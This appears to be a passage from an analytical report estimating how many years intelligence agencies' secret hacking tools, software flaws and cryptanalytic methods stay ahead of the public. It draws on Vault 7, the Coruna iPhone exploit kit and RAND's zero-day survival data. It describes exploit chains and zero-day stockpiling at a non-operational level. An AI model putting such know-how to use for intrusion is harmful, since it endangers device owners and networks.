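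The files also referred to flaws that makers did not know about. WikiLeaks claimed that the CIA had dozens of zero-day exploits for iPhones, Android phones and Windows, some developed itself and others obtained from the NSA, the FBI, GCHQ and private contractors. Apple replied that it had already fixed many of the iPhone flaws. On 17 March 2017 Cisco announced that the files had led it to a previously unknown flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches, which could give an outsider full control of them. The CIA had known of that flaw at least since the theft, about eleven months earlier, and possibly for years.

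Some of the tools in the files had certainly been used. In April 2017 Symantec linked them to Longhorn, a group that had attacked 40 targets in at least 16 countries since 2011 or earlier. The strongest link was a CIA record of when developers had added features to one tool, because Longhorn's malware had gained the same features at about the same times. Longhorn had therefore operated for about six years before outsiders could connect it to the CIA's documents.

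### How much Vault 7 can prove

These files support a good case that the lead is small. The CIA copied other people's malware, took exploits from partners and contractors, and wrote a manual for a laptop attack after a researcher had described a similar one in a talk. Many of its tools required an officer or agent with physical access to the target's computer. Such access is hard for outsiders to match, but tools that rely on it do not need to be as sophisticated.

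The counterargument is that the files are a poor guide to the agency's best work, because they cover only part of one unit's output and a wiki mostly records what developers needed to tell one another. The CIA's own review, which a task force completed in October 2017 and Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020, supports this view. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the unit's tools, which the CIA had protected better than the rest. It could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data had been stolen, a more than hundredfold range.

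The reply is a good objection to using Vault 7 to argue that the CIA had no lead, but it does not show that the missing tools were more advanced. The final version of a tool is usually a more reliable form of the design that developers had already discussed on the wiki, and a revolutionary technique would probably have left some trace there. The files are therefore good evidence that the unit's everyday work was close to the public state of the art in 2016, but much weaker evidence about its few best projects.

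The same review found that the unit's developers had shared administrator passwords and that the agency would probably not have noticed the loss if the thief had secretly given the files to another state. Public lists of stolen arsenals may omit thefts by other states.

### Coruna: 23 exploits for the iPhone

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit that could break into iPhones running any version of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. A victim only had to open a web page. Apple puts several barriers between a web page and the rest of the phone, so the kit had to use a chain of exploits, each getting past one barrier.

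| Barrier | Exploits in the kit |
|---|---|
| The browser's ordinary protection against running foreign code | 5 |
| A check, built into newer Apple chips, for tampering with memory addresses | 5 |
| The sandbox that keeps the browser away from other apps | 2 |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 6 |
| A further layer that protects the phone's memory even from the kernel | 5 |

The kit identified the phone and its software version, then assembled a suitable chain from these 23 parts. Google counted five complete chains, called the engineering extremely good, and found that the most advanced exploits used non-public techniques.

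Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only chosen visitors from a particular area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone. They accidentally deployed a test version that left the developers' internal names readable, and Google learned from it that the kit was called Coruna.

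None of the flaws was still a zero-day when Google saw these groups use the kit, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple had patched the newest browser flaw in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. The 2025 attacks worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them.

The unpublished techniques are better evidence of a technical lead. Google could not identify which software update, if any, had stopped each of the five exploits that defeated the chip's check on memory addresses, and none of the five was listed in the public catalogue of flaws. Google had one of these exploits by February 2025 and still described the kit's best techniques as non-public in March 2026. The lead was therefore at least a year for any of those techniques captured in February 2025, and probably two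 or more, because the developers seem to have finished this version around December 2023.

### The link to Operation Triangulation

Two of Coruna's exploits used flaws that had already appeared in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. Kaspersky discovered that campaign in 2023, when it noticed suspicious traffic from phones on its own office Wi-Fi. The oldest traces dated from about four years earlier, in 2019. Both flaws were zero-days until Kaspersky's investigation led Apple to fix them.

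Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the exploit code and concluded that the Coruna kit contains an updated version of the exploit used in Triangulation. Using the same flaws would not prove a connection, since their details had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. The kit also has four other kernel exploits that Kaspersky had not seen in Triangulation. All five share the same framework, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky had exposed Triangulation.

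The most telling detail is that Coruna's copy of the old Triangulation exploit includes checks the exploit did not need. Apple blocked the exploit in a test version of iOS 16.5, yet the copy checks for iOS 17.2, released in December 2023, and for processors that appeared that autumn. Kaspersky's explanation is that the newer exploits needed these checks, and that the old one acquired them when the developers rebuilt it from shared source code. Someone who had only captured a finished copy of the exploit would have had great difficulty adding them. Whoever maintained Coruna very probably had the original source code, and kept working after two valuable zero-days became public.

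This evidence does not establish who wrote the kit. The comments in the code are in native English, and Kaspersky believes the framework was built for espionage. Russia's security service blamed the NSA for Triangulation in 2023 without publishing technical proof, and Kaspersky did not endorse the accusation. Google has not named the surveillance company or its customer. The company may have written the kit, bought it from a government contractor or obtained it from someone who had stolen it. Google also does not know how the kit reached the Russian and Chinese groups, though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. If a private company wrote the kit, any technical lead belonged to that company before it belonged to a state.

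### Where the advantage lay

The three arsenals show what the lead consisted of, but not whether it was growing or shrinking, because they come from different organisations and different years.

| Arsenal | State of the files | Longest documented technical lead | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA Windows exploits | 2013 | ≥ 5 years, for EternalBlue | Unspent flaws |
| CIA files | April 2016 | About 11 months or more, for the Cisco flaw | Assembly and physical access |
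| Coruna | About December 2023 | ≥ 1 year and probably ≥ 2, for unpublished techniques | Assembly and upkeep, with some secret method |

EternalBlue has the longest lead, but it is poor evidence of secret science because a Chinese group was able to build a closely related exploit, probably from a recording of an attack. An agency that has found enough flaws the public hasn't can be years ahead on every one of them without knowing any technique that would be unfamiliar to a good outside researcher.

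Of the three arsenals, Coruna comes closest to showing a lead in method. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws. A secret technique can therefore remain useful after a particular flaw is patched, much as differential cryptanalysis could be used against one cipher after another. But the unpublished techniques were only part of the kit, which also relied on familiar kinds of flaw. Most of its value came from the work of keeping it effective against more than four years of iPhone versions.

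That kind of advantage disappears quickly when development stops. Two of Coruna's exploits against the iPhone's memory protection still worked on versions of iOS released in early 2024, but the kit could not use them there because it had no browser exploit that worked on versions released after December 2023.

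## How long secret software flaws stay secret

A hacking kit lasts only as long as the flaws it depends on. A leak shows those flaws at only one point in time, so measuring how long a typical flaw stays secret requires tracking many flaws from the day they are discovered. Ablon and Bogart, who measured how quickly developers turn flaws into exploits, also had the dates needed to do this.

### One group's exploits

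The data came from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated its stock of exploits as a stand-in for a capable state's. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Another 20 to 30 were too sensitive to include.

Three analysts went through the group's files to find out when it discovered each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the rest of the web for signs that an outsider had made it public. A post counted as disclosure even if its author thought the flaw was an ordinary bug.

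| What had happened to the flaw by March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software the maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software the maker had abandoned | 13 |
| An outsider had made it public | 75 |
| BUSBY had made it public | 8 |
| The maker had removed it unknowingly while rewriting code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart measured lifetimes using 127 of these exploits. Each had a known discovery date, and either its flaw was still secret in maintained software or an outsider had made it public.

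### Counting the flaws that were still secret

Of the 127 flaws, 63 had become public and 64 were still secret when the study ended. The 64 are censored cases, meaning that only the minimum time they stayed secret is known. The 63 public flaws had stayed secret for only about 2.3 years on average, but counting them alone would seriously understate how long flaws stay secret, because flaws that become public quickly are more likely to do so before a study ends.

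Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, uses each case for as long as it was observed. A flaw that BUSBY found eighteen months before the study ended contributes to the estimate for those eighteen months, without any guess about what happened to it later. In the first year after discovery, 26 of the 127 flaws became public, which left about 79% secret. The study ended before another five were a year old, leaving 96 to follow into the second year. Of those, 10 became public, or about 10%. Multiplying 79% by the 90% that stayed secret through the second year gives 71% still secret after two years.

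Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter of flaws became public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years. The last figure is fragile because it depends on one flaw becoming public, out of only three still under observation after nine years.

Calculating the mean life requires a further assumption, because nobody knows how long the longest-lived flaws will last. Ablon and Bogart assumed that a secret flaw runs the same risk of becoming public at every age. Their yearly counts imply that they observed the 127 flaws for a combined total of about 434 years. The 63 publications in that time give a rate of 0.145 per flaw per year. The mean life is the inverse, 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

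If secret flaws become public at a constant rate of 0.145 per year, the share still secret after *t* years is e^(−0.145*t*). This formula gives the time it should take for any given share to become public, and comparing that with the observed time tests whether the rate is constant.

| Share of flaws that have become public | Constant-risk prediction | Ablon and Bogart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
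| One half | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Three quarters | 9.6 years | 9.5 years |

The model fits well except near the start, when flaws became public faster than it predicts. Under the model, about 48% of flaws would stay secret for at least five years, so EternalBlue's five years of secrecy were ordinary.

Ablon and Bogart's mean of 6.9 years leaves out 21 flaws that makers removed without noticing them, which also ends a flaw's secret life as defined here. If those flaws had been observed for as long as the others on average, counting them would reduce the mean to about six years. The correction might be larger for other groups, since exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because code was rewritten, and that independent discovery was less common.

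People in the exploit trade are content with shorter lifetimes. One development team said its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, while the team preferred its flaws to expire after 18 months so that it could sell replacements. These figures are commercial expectations, not measurements, and Ablon and Bogart describe the 12-month figure as more of an emotional benchmark. But the nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders did not last long. Software makers removed the flaws behind two of them by rewriting code, and the other seven became public after an average of 1.4 years.

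### Why 5.7% a year does not match 6.9 years

The study also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days in a year. If every flaw faced that risk each year, half would still be secret after nearly 12 years, and the mean life would be 17 years. A mean life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of about 13.5%, more than twice as high.

The difference comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.7%. They divided the 14 years into one-year periods. At the end of each period, they worked out what share of the group's stock of exploits had become public, then removed those exploits before starting the next period. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares.

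The stock in this calculation included exploits for abandoned software, exploits whose flaws had disappeared when the code was rewritten, and uncertain cases. In a typical year, less than half of the stock were secret flaws in maintained software. If only those flaws are counted, the share made public each year rises to roughly a tenth.

The age of the stock also matters. About 21% of flaws became public in their first year, but only about 11% a year did so afterwards. In a long-established stock, many flaws are already past that riskier first year, and the newest have been there for only part of the year. A median also gives little weight to a few unusually bad years.

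The 5.7% is therefore useful to someone managing a mixed stock of flaws, but the study's figure for the chance that a newly found flaw will become public within a year is 21%. That figure would still be 14% if all 58 of the abandoned, rewritten and uncertain cases were included and none of them became public in its first year. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), an article for the website Lawfare, mistakenly presented the 5.7% as the chance for a newly found flaw, and many readers have done the same.

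### One flaw in five

The Shadow Brokers leak offers a rough check on how often outsiders find secret flaws. By Schneier's count, the files included five serious Windows zero-days, and outsiders found one of them between 2013, when the files were current, and the patches of March 2017. If four in five flaws typically stay secret for about four years, the chance that outsiders will find a given flaw is roughly 5% a year.

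The leak is consistent with the 5.7% figure, but five cases are too few to distinguish between the two RAND rates. The 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from 0.5% to 72%, which corresponds to a yearly risk between about 0.1% and 27%. If the true risk were 13.5% a year, there would still be about a 27% chance that no more than one of the five became public in four years. Some of the exploits also shared a flaw, and the one rediscovery may not have been independent.

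### Flaws that two people reported

Another way to estimate rediscovery is to count how often two or more parties report the same flaw to the software's maker. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) did this for serious flaws in four widely used programs.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
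| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version, published in July 2017, counted 468 duplicates among 3,397 Chrome flaws. *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), a blog post, checked those records and found that most of the duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw more than once. The post estimated that only about 45 of the duplicates were real, or 1.3% of the flaws.

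Herr and Schneier admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) and checked the Chrome records by hand. Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave an interim Chrome rate of 6.2% in slides for a panel discussion, and the final version in October put it at 10.8%. The blog post's 1.3% was probably too low, because it counted only duplicates with an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. One flaw in the final data has no such entry, although a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's CERT and an independent bug hunter had reported it ten days apart.

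In the first version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws. They suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim because no public data show what kinds of flaw an intelligence agency holds.

Herr and colleagues contrast their 10.8% to 21.9% with RAND's 5.7% and call the gap striking. The gap is much smaller if their range is compared with the 21% of BUSBY's flaws that became public in their first year. Even that comparison is loose, because the two studies measure different periods. For BUSBY's flaws, the period began when a group found a flaw and kept it secret. In the other study, it began when someone reported the flaw to its maker, and in practice it ended when the maker published a fix, since few people report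 a flaw that already has one. For open-source software, the fix can come as little as seven days after the report.

The rates are too low as estimates for a full year of secrecy because the window is short. They are probably too high for an agency's stock because they cover flaws that someone had just reported, which many other people may have been about to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down. Agencies presumably hold more of the most severe kind.

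Better data have been slow to appear. RAND later collected public information on zero-day lifespans to model US Marine Corps cyber purchases, but had problems with both the number and the quality of the sources.

### Rivals who do not publish

Critics of government secrecy worry that a rival agency will find the same flaw and also keep it secret. Clary objects that public disclosure is a poor proxy for this risk. His objection applies to both the RAND study and the bug-report study. He thinks figures based on public disclosure may overstate the risk, since agencies with different targets may search different software. He quotes the security specialists Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who saw no clear evidence that the zero-days used by Russia and China overlap with American ones.

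That is a weak argument for safety, because outsiders would rarely see such evidence even if the overlap were large. Ablon and Bogart thought it could be larger than the overlap they measured, because private groups may search for similar flaws with similar methods, or smaller, because those groups tend to stop looking once they have a few flaws for a given target. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, found that outside bug hunters, companies' own security teams and attackers discover different kinds of flaws. Reports from the first two groups are therefore an uncertain guide to what attackers have. Rediscovery rates also leave out flaws that a rival acquires without discovering them, as two Chinese groups did with NSA exploits.

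The objection matters a great deal to an agency deciding whether to warn a software maker, but less for measuring a technical lead, because that lead ends only when someone else finds the flaw and makes it public.

### What faster searching by AI does to the rate

BUSBY's data end in 2016, when people and conventional testing programs did the searching. Since 2025, AI models have found large numbers of flaws, some in decades-old code. The age of such a flaw is counted from the day a programmer made the mistake, so it doesn't show how long anyone secretly knew about it. An agency may have found the flaw last year or never.

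Old flaws still matter to the estimate because they show that a new kind of search can find a flaw that has survived many years of searching. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it independently within days of each other in 2014. A constant yearly risk of discovery is a poor model of such events, because a new method can raise the risk at once for every flaw it can find, including those that had seemed safest.

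Nobody has yet repeated RAND's study for the years since 2025, so the size of the increase in the yearly rate is unknown. The mean life is the inverse of that rate, so doubling the rate would halve the mean life.

| Rate at which flaws become public | Mean secret life | Time until half are public | Still secret after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's rate (0.145 a year) | 6.9 years | 4.8 years | 65% |
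| Twice that rate | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 42% |
| Four times | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 18% |
| Ten times | 8 months | 6 months | 1% |

If AI found ten times as many flaws, it would not necessarily find the ones an agency holds ten times as fast, because it might mostly find flaws that no agency had noticed or wanted. The reported totals can't show whether this is the case, because they include minor flaws and flaws in software that few targets use.

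There are reasons to expect only a small overlap between the flaws outsiders find and those states keep secret. Ablon and Bogart advised exploit developers to search the most complex parts of a program, which automated testing and bug hunters are less likely to reach. If the NSA uses whole classes of flaw unknown to outsiders, as its staff have claimed, public AI tools might find the easier flaws and miss the agency's best ones.

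The case for a large overlap is that an AI model can read code and reason about it, much as a skilled human analyst does, whereas conventional testing programs mostly feed a program random input and wait for it to crash. A model can also be run repeatedly on complex code that may deter a bug hunter with limited time. BUSBY's data also give no sign that some kinds of flaw are protected from discovery. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, platform, kind of exploit and whether the source code was public, and none of these reliably predicted a long life. With only 63 publications, though, they could have missed a real difference.

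The truth may lie between these positions, with AI able to find some of an agency's flaws but not others. Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws, and public AI tools make half of them ten times as likely to become public in any year and leave the rest unaffected. After three years about 33 would still be secret, all but one of them flaws the tools could not find. The average life of the 100 flaws would have fallen sharply, but the hardest to find would last as long as before.

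The agency could also hold as many flaws as before, even if each stayed secret for less time, by finding new ones faster. In the long run, the number it holds equals the number it finds each year multiplied by the average number of years each stays secret. An agency that finds 20 a year and keeps them secret for an average of 6.9 years will hold about 138. If the average fell to 1.7 years, it would hold about 34, but if it used AI to find flaws four times as fast, it would hold about 136.

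## Combining the cases into an estimate in years

Researchers could measure how long software flaws stay secret because one private group let them study its files. Nobody has opened a comparable archive of codebreaking methods or hacking tools, so an estimate for those must rely on the few cases with known dates.

### The dated cases

A lead marked ≥ is a minimum. Confidence in a date is high if a dated document, a patch or a publication establishes it. Confidence is medium if the date depends on someone's memory, an inference or a leaked file of uncertain age, and low if it depends on anonymous officials or on a paper written long after the idea.

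| Capability and start | Kind | Technical lead (years) | Exposure delay (years) | Confidence in start / end | Lead censored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stray signals, 1943 or 1951 | Method | 34 to 42 | Unknown | Medium / high | No |
| Public-key encryption in principle, 1970 | Method | 6.4 | Unknown | High / high | No |
| Public-key encryption with primes, 1973 | Method | 3.4 | Unknown | High / high | No |
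| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Method | ≥ 16 | Unknown | Medium / high | Yes |
| Simple key exchange, 1974 to 1976 | Method | 0.3 to 2.8 | Unknown | Low / high | No |
| Knapsack encryption, 1977 | Method | Public first | None | None / high | No |
| Attack on the first SHA, 1993 to 1995 | Method | 3 to 5 | Unknown | Medium / high | No |
| MD5 collision variant in Flame, 2010 | Method | ≥ 2 | Unknown | High / high | Yes |
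| fast16, 2005 | Tool | Unknown | ≤ 20.8 | High / high | Yes |
| Stuxnet, 2007 | Tool | Unknown | 2.6 | Medium / high | Yes |
| Hard-drive firmware implant, 2008 | Tool | ≥ 5 | ≥ 5 | Medium / high | Yes |
| Radio retroreflectors, 2008 | Tool | ≥ 5 | Unknown | Medium / high | Yes |
| Coruna's unpublished techniques, 2025 or earlier | Tool | ≥ 1 | ≥ 1 | High / still open | Yes |
| Shortcut flaw used by Fanny, 2008 | Flaw | ≥ 1.9 | 6.5 | High / high | Yes |
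| EternalBlue, 2012 or earlier | Flaw | ≥ 5 | ≥ 5 | Low / high | Yes |
| Flaw behind EternalRomance, 2013 | Flaw | ≥ 3.2 | ≥ 1 | Medium / high | Yes |
| Windows zero-day copied by APT31, 2013 | Flaw | ≥ 3.7 | Unknown | Medium / high | Yes |
| Cisco switch flaw, 2016 | Flaw | ≥ 0.9 | Unknown | High / high | Yes |

Linear cryptanalysis has no row in the table because nobody has shown that the NSA knew it before Matsui published. The CIA's Sonic Screwdriver has none because its manual is dated four months after a public talk on a similar attack.

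Evidence besides the compile stamp supports the start date for fast16. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program checked for security products from Sygate, which Symantec bought in August 2005 and whose products went off sale by that November. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* puts an attack in 2005, but nobody has named a victim, so the exposure delay remains a maximum.

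Stuxnet's delay runs from November 2007, when its makers used an early version against Iran, to the worm's discovery in mid-2010. Symantec did not reveal the early version until February 2013, more than five years after it was used.

A careless start date can change the estimated lead considerably. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all of GCHQ's public-key work to 1973, which would roughly halve the lead in the basic idea. For SHA, *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* mentions a report that the NSA had found a collision attack faster than brute force. If the report is right, the agency had an actual attack by 1995 and not just a suspicion.

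Coruna counts as a state case only if a state had its techniques early. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of L3Harris, an American government contractor, said the company's hacking division had developed at least part of Coruna.

### Medians, ranges and one long case

Sixteen of these cases have a technical lead that can be measured. The medians below use the lowest value for each lead and count knapsack encryption, which public researchers invented first, as zero.

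| Group | Number of leads | Median (years) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 3.2 | Public first to 42 |
| Tools | 3 | ≥ 5 | ≥ 1 to ≥ 5 |
| Flaws | 5 | ≥ 3.2 | ≥ 0.9 to ≥ 5 |
| Began before 1980 | 6 | 4.9 | Public first to 42 |
| Began 1980 to 1999 | 1 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Began 2000 or later | 9 | ≥ 3.2 | ≥ 0.9 to ≥ 5 |

The drop from 4.9 to 3.2 years does not establish that leads have shrunk, because all six early cases are methods, while eight of the nine recent ones are tools or flaws. Recent leads have also had less time to grow, since a lead that began in 2008 could have been measured at no more than 18 years by 2026. The errors in the NSA's own designs and Snow's testimony are better evidence of a decline, at least in codebreaking.

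A few long cases have a large effect on the mean and very little on the median.

| Leads included | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Without differential cryptanalysis | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Without stray signals | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Without either | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Differential cryptanalysis, the secret behind the DES tables, adds 0.7 years to the mean and 0.1 to the median. If the NSA had kept it secret for 60 years instead of 16, the mean would rise to 8.4 and the median would stay at 3.3, because the median depends only on how the cases rank. The two longest cases account for more than half of the total years, so an argument from DES alone relies on one of the least typical cases on record.

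The means and medians above are too low because they treat minimums as exact lengths. Survival analysis, which RAND used for software flaws, corrects for this and gives a median of 6.4 years. That figure is fragile because only three leads are known to have lasted that long. It also assumes that leads with only a known minimum length were otherwise like the rest. A typical documented lead probably lasted between three and six years.

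The seven known exposure delays have a median of five years. This is similar to the technical leads only by coincidence, and the delays should not be used to estimate those leads.

### Which cases are missing, and which way that pushes

These cases exclude capabilities that are still secret, so true leads may be longer. Agencies also choose what to declassify. Ellis wrote that his profession normally reveals its secrets only for historical accuracy, once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. He promised to mention only techniques that were already public, so his history can include only leads that had ended.

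Even captured tools leave gaps in the evidence. When Google Threat Intelligence Group published its analysis of Coruna, 11 of the 23 exploits had no entry in the public catalogue of flaws, although the group had traced six of them to a particular Apple update. It is hard to tell whether or when an outsider independently found an unlisted flaw.

A list of well-known cases has the opposite bias and will overstate the typical lead. Writers retell the story of DES because the NSA was so far ahead, but few mention Williamson's key exchange, which may have been only three months ahead of the public version.

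The record rarely includes cases in which public researchers discovered a technique first. If an agency's mathematicians learn a technique from a conference paper, they have no discovery to declassify and no reason to announce that they were behind. Knapsack encryption is on the list only because Ellis admitted that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated it. The absence of most such cases also makes the agencies' lead look too long.

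The median of the 16 leads is 3.3 years, but missing cases could change it considerably. Adding ten unrecorded cases in which the public came first would reduce it to about one year, while adding ten secret capabilities with leads of at least ten years would raise it to 5.7. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many cases of either kind exist, so no statistical method can correct for them. The 16 leads are also not independent, since the firmware implant and the retroreflectors came from one leaked catalogue and three of the five flaws came from the Shadow Brokers.

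Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States and Britain. The makers of fast16 and Coruna are unconfirmed, but they may also be American. *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2013) reports that the US Defense Department's codebreaking programme had about 35,000 people and $11 billion a year. Most other states have far less, so an estimate based on American cases probably overstates their leads. China may be an exception, at least for flaws. The Buckeye group's own Windows zero-day stayed secret for at least two years and eleven months, close to the median for the American flaws.

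### Thirty years, three years or no lead in method

Some outsiders believe that the NSA is roughly 30 years ahead of published cryptography. They infer this from earlier cases in which public researchers worked something out and found that an agency already knew it. Their examples are the tables in DES, public-key encryption and the elliptic-curve weakness that the NSA is suspected of planting in a random number generator.

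The best argument for this view is that only finished leads can be dated, so a 30-year lead that began in 2000 would still be invisible. The NSA also has the resources to build one. Schneier reports that the codebreaking programme's research budget was $440 million a year, probably more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptographic research. Officials have also hinted at a large secret advance. A senior official told the journalist James Bamford that the agency had made an "enormous breakthrough" in codebreaking several years before 2012. In a secret budget document leaked in 2013, the Director of National Intelligence wrote of investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities".

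A 30-year lead is hard to reconcile with the 16 leads that have ended, of which only the one in stray signals lasted that long. GCHQ's longest lead in public-key encryption was 6.4 years, and outsiders described the elliptic-curve weakness little more than a year after the generator became a standard. An agency 30 years ahead in hash functions would also probably not have released SHA in a form that it had to repair two years later.

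A rival estimate is that the lead is about three years across cryptography, and up to ten in narrow areas that receive little outside attention. Its supporters compare the NSA to a research group that pulls ahead in a specialty by investing heavily in it. They argue that the episodes behind the 30-year figure, even if all were significant, would imply a lead of only about five years. Some people who think the codebreaking lead is substantial estimate a smaller lead in hacking, perhaps two years.

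Three years is close to the median of the dated cases and to Snow's "small handful of years", but the estimate fits the longest leads poorly. The lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted at least 16 years, and the technique could be used against many ciphers, so it was hardly a minor specialty. Supporters can reply that nearly all of cryptography was neglected in 1974, but then the ten-year ceiling for neglected fields is too low. The lead in stray signals was more than three times that ceiling.

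There may be other leads like it. Blaze saw hints in declassified papers from the 1970s of large automatic systems for intercepting Morse code across wide blocks of radio spectrum. Sampo Syreeni replied in 2008 that he had never seen comparable algorithms in the open signal-processing literature he knew. If the agency had them in the 1970s, its lead would have been about 30 years by 2008. But the papers are heavily redacted, and Syreeni was guessing at what the systems could do. Waters reports that Snow also said on the 2010 panel that the government had expensive "toys" for command and control that companies did not have yet.

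On a third view, the agencies' methods are only as good as those of outside researchers, or even worse, and their lead comes from access, money and legal powers. Lawson took a similar position in 2010. The Equation Group's implants used published ciphers such as RC6 and AES, which would be odd if the agency could break them easily or had much better ones. But it might have avoided its own designs because they would have identified it.

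Schneier's arithmetic supports this view for modern ciphers. In 2013 the practical limit for trying every key was below 80 bits, and the shortest keys in common use had 128. A practical secret method would have to save at least 48 bits of work. The best attack on DES saved 17, and it needed 70 terabytes of known messages encrypted under a single key. To read ordinary traffic, an agency would need an attack that worked with little more known text than the predictable opening of a Word document.

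An attacker with enough money could break DES without any secret method. The cr.yp.to blog cites a 1997 estimate by the cryptographer Michael Wiener that a $1 million machine could find each key in 35 minutes, or about $13 a key if the machine ran for five years. The NSA's estimates from the 1970s would have implied about $30,000 a key. Anyone who trusted the agency's figures would have badly underestimated what a rich attacker could do.

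People who hold this view also point out that the NSA had no lead over IBM in differential cryptanalysis. That is relevant to who employs the best mathematicians, but it does not shorten the NSA's lead over the public.

Superior access does not explain the unpublished collision attack in Flame or Coruna's techniques for defeating Apple's memory checks. It explains only part of the firmware implant, even if the NSA had the drive makers' manuals. Schneier himself thought the agency very probably had codebreaking techniques unknown to academics, but he doubted that they would work against real messages.

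Each of these estimates fits some of the evidence. Three years is reasonable for methods that many outsiders study, and a lead of decades is possible in fields they ignore. Access and money explain much of what agencies achieve in practice, but they are not measured in years and cannot replace either estimate. A single figure for all secret capabilities would hide the differences between fields.

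### Estimates for methods, tools and flaws

The estimates below apply only to discoveries that a leading agency made before the public did and kept secret, not to everything the agency can do, since it learns much of that from published work. Each range is meant to cover the middle half of leads, so about one in four would be shorter and one in four longer.

| Kind of capability | Central estimate | Middle half | Confidence | What would change the estimate |
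|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method in a field many outsiders study | 3 years | 1 to 6 years | Medium | A leak or declassified paper describing a general attack on modern ciphers that outsiders still lack |
| Method in a field few outsiders study | 15 years | 10 to 35 years | Low | Declassified dates for the NSA's work on radio signals or its first knowledge of differential cryptanalysis |
| Tool | 5 years | 3 to 8 years | Low | An older public description of a similar tool, or a leak of an agency's best-protected projects |
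| Flaw, before AI-assisted searching | 5 years | 1.5 to 9.5 years | Medium | A repeat of RAND's study with an agency's own flaws, or with flaws found since 2025 |

Only the estimate for flaws comes from a measured distribution. It is rounded from RAND's figures for 127 flaws. The leaks give a median lead of 3.2 years, which is compatible with the estimate because all five leads behind that median are minimums. Applying the estimate to an agency is still a judgement, because the 127 flaws belonged to a private group.

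The other three rows rest mostly on judgement. The range for well-studied methods is based on GCHQ's results, SHA, Flame and Snow's testimony, and on the assumption that the unknown long leads and the unrecorded cases of public priority roughly cancel out. The range for neglected fields depends on just two cases, differential cryptanalysis and stray signals, and on the decision to call cryptography in 1974 neglected. For tools, the central figure is the median of three minimum leads. The upper end allows for the possibility that those leads were longer, and the lower end reflects how quickly hobbyists rebuilt the NSA's devices once they knew what to build.

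For a secret capability of unknown kind, five years is a reasonable central guess for the lead, with a middle 50% range of roughly two to ten years. This is also a judgement, based on the range of three to six years for a typical documented lead and widened to allow for cases nobody has seen. Someone planning for a capable attacker should use the upper end of the range, because the true lead would exceed the central figure about half the time.

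## Whether the past lead carries over to AI

Agencies or their contractors developed most of the past capabilities in secret. AI-driven hacking is different because private companies build the strongest AI models and supply them to the agencies. A state could still be ahead of the public by having a better model, building a better system around the same model, or using that system against targets that nobody else can reach. The historical estimates don't apply equally to all three.

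### The conditions behind the old leads

The longest leads began when agencies employed a large share of the people who understood the subject. Today most specialists in frontier AI, the most capable current models, work for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, as saying in August 2026 that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, but that the rapid improvement of newer systems was driving it to obtain them more aggressively.

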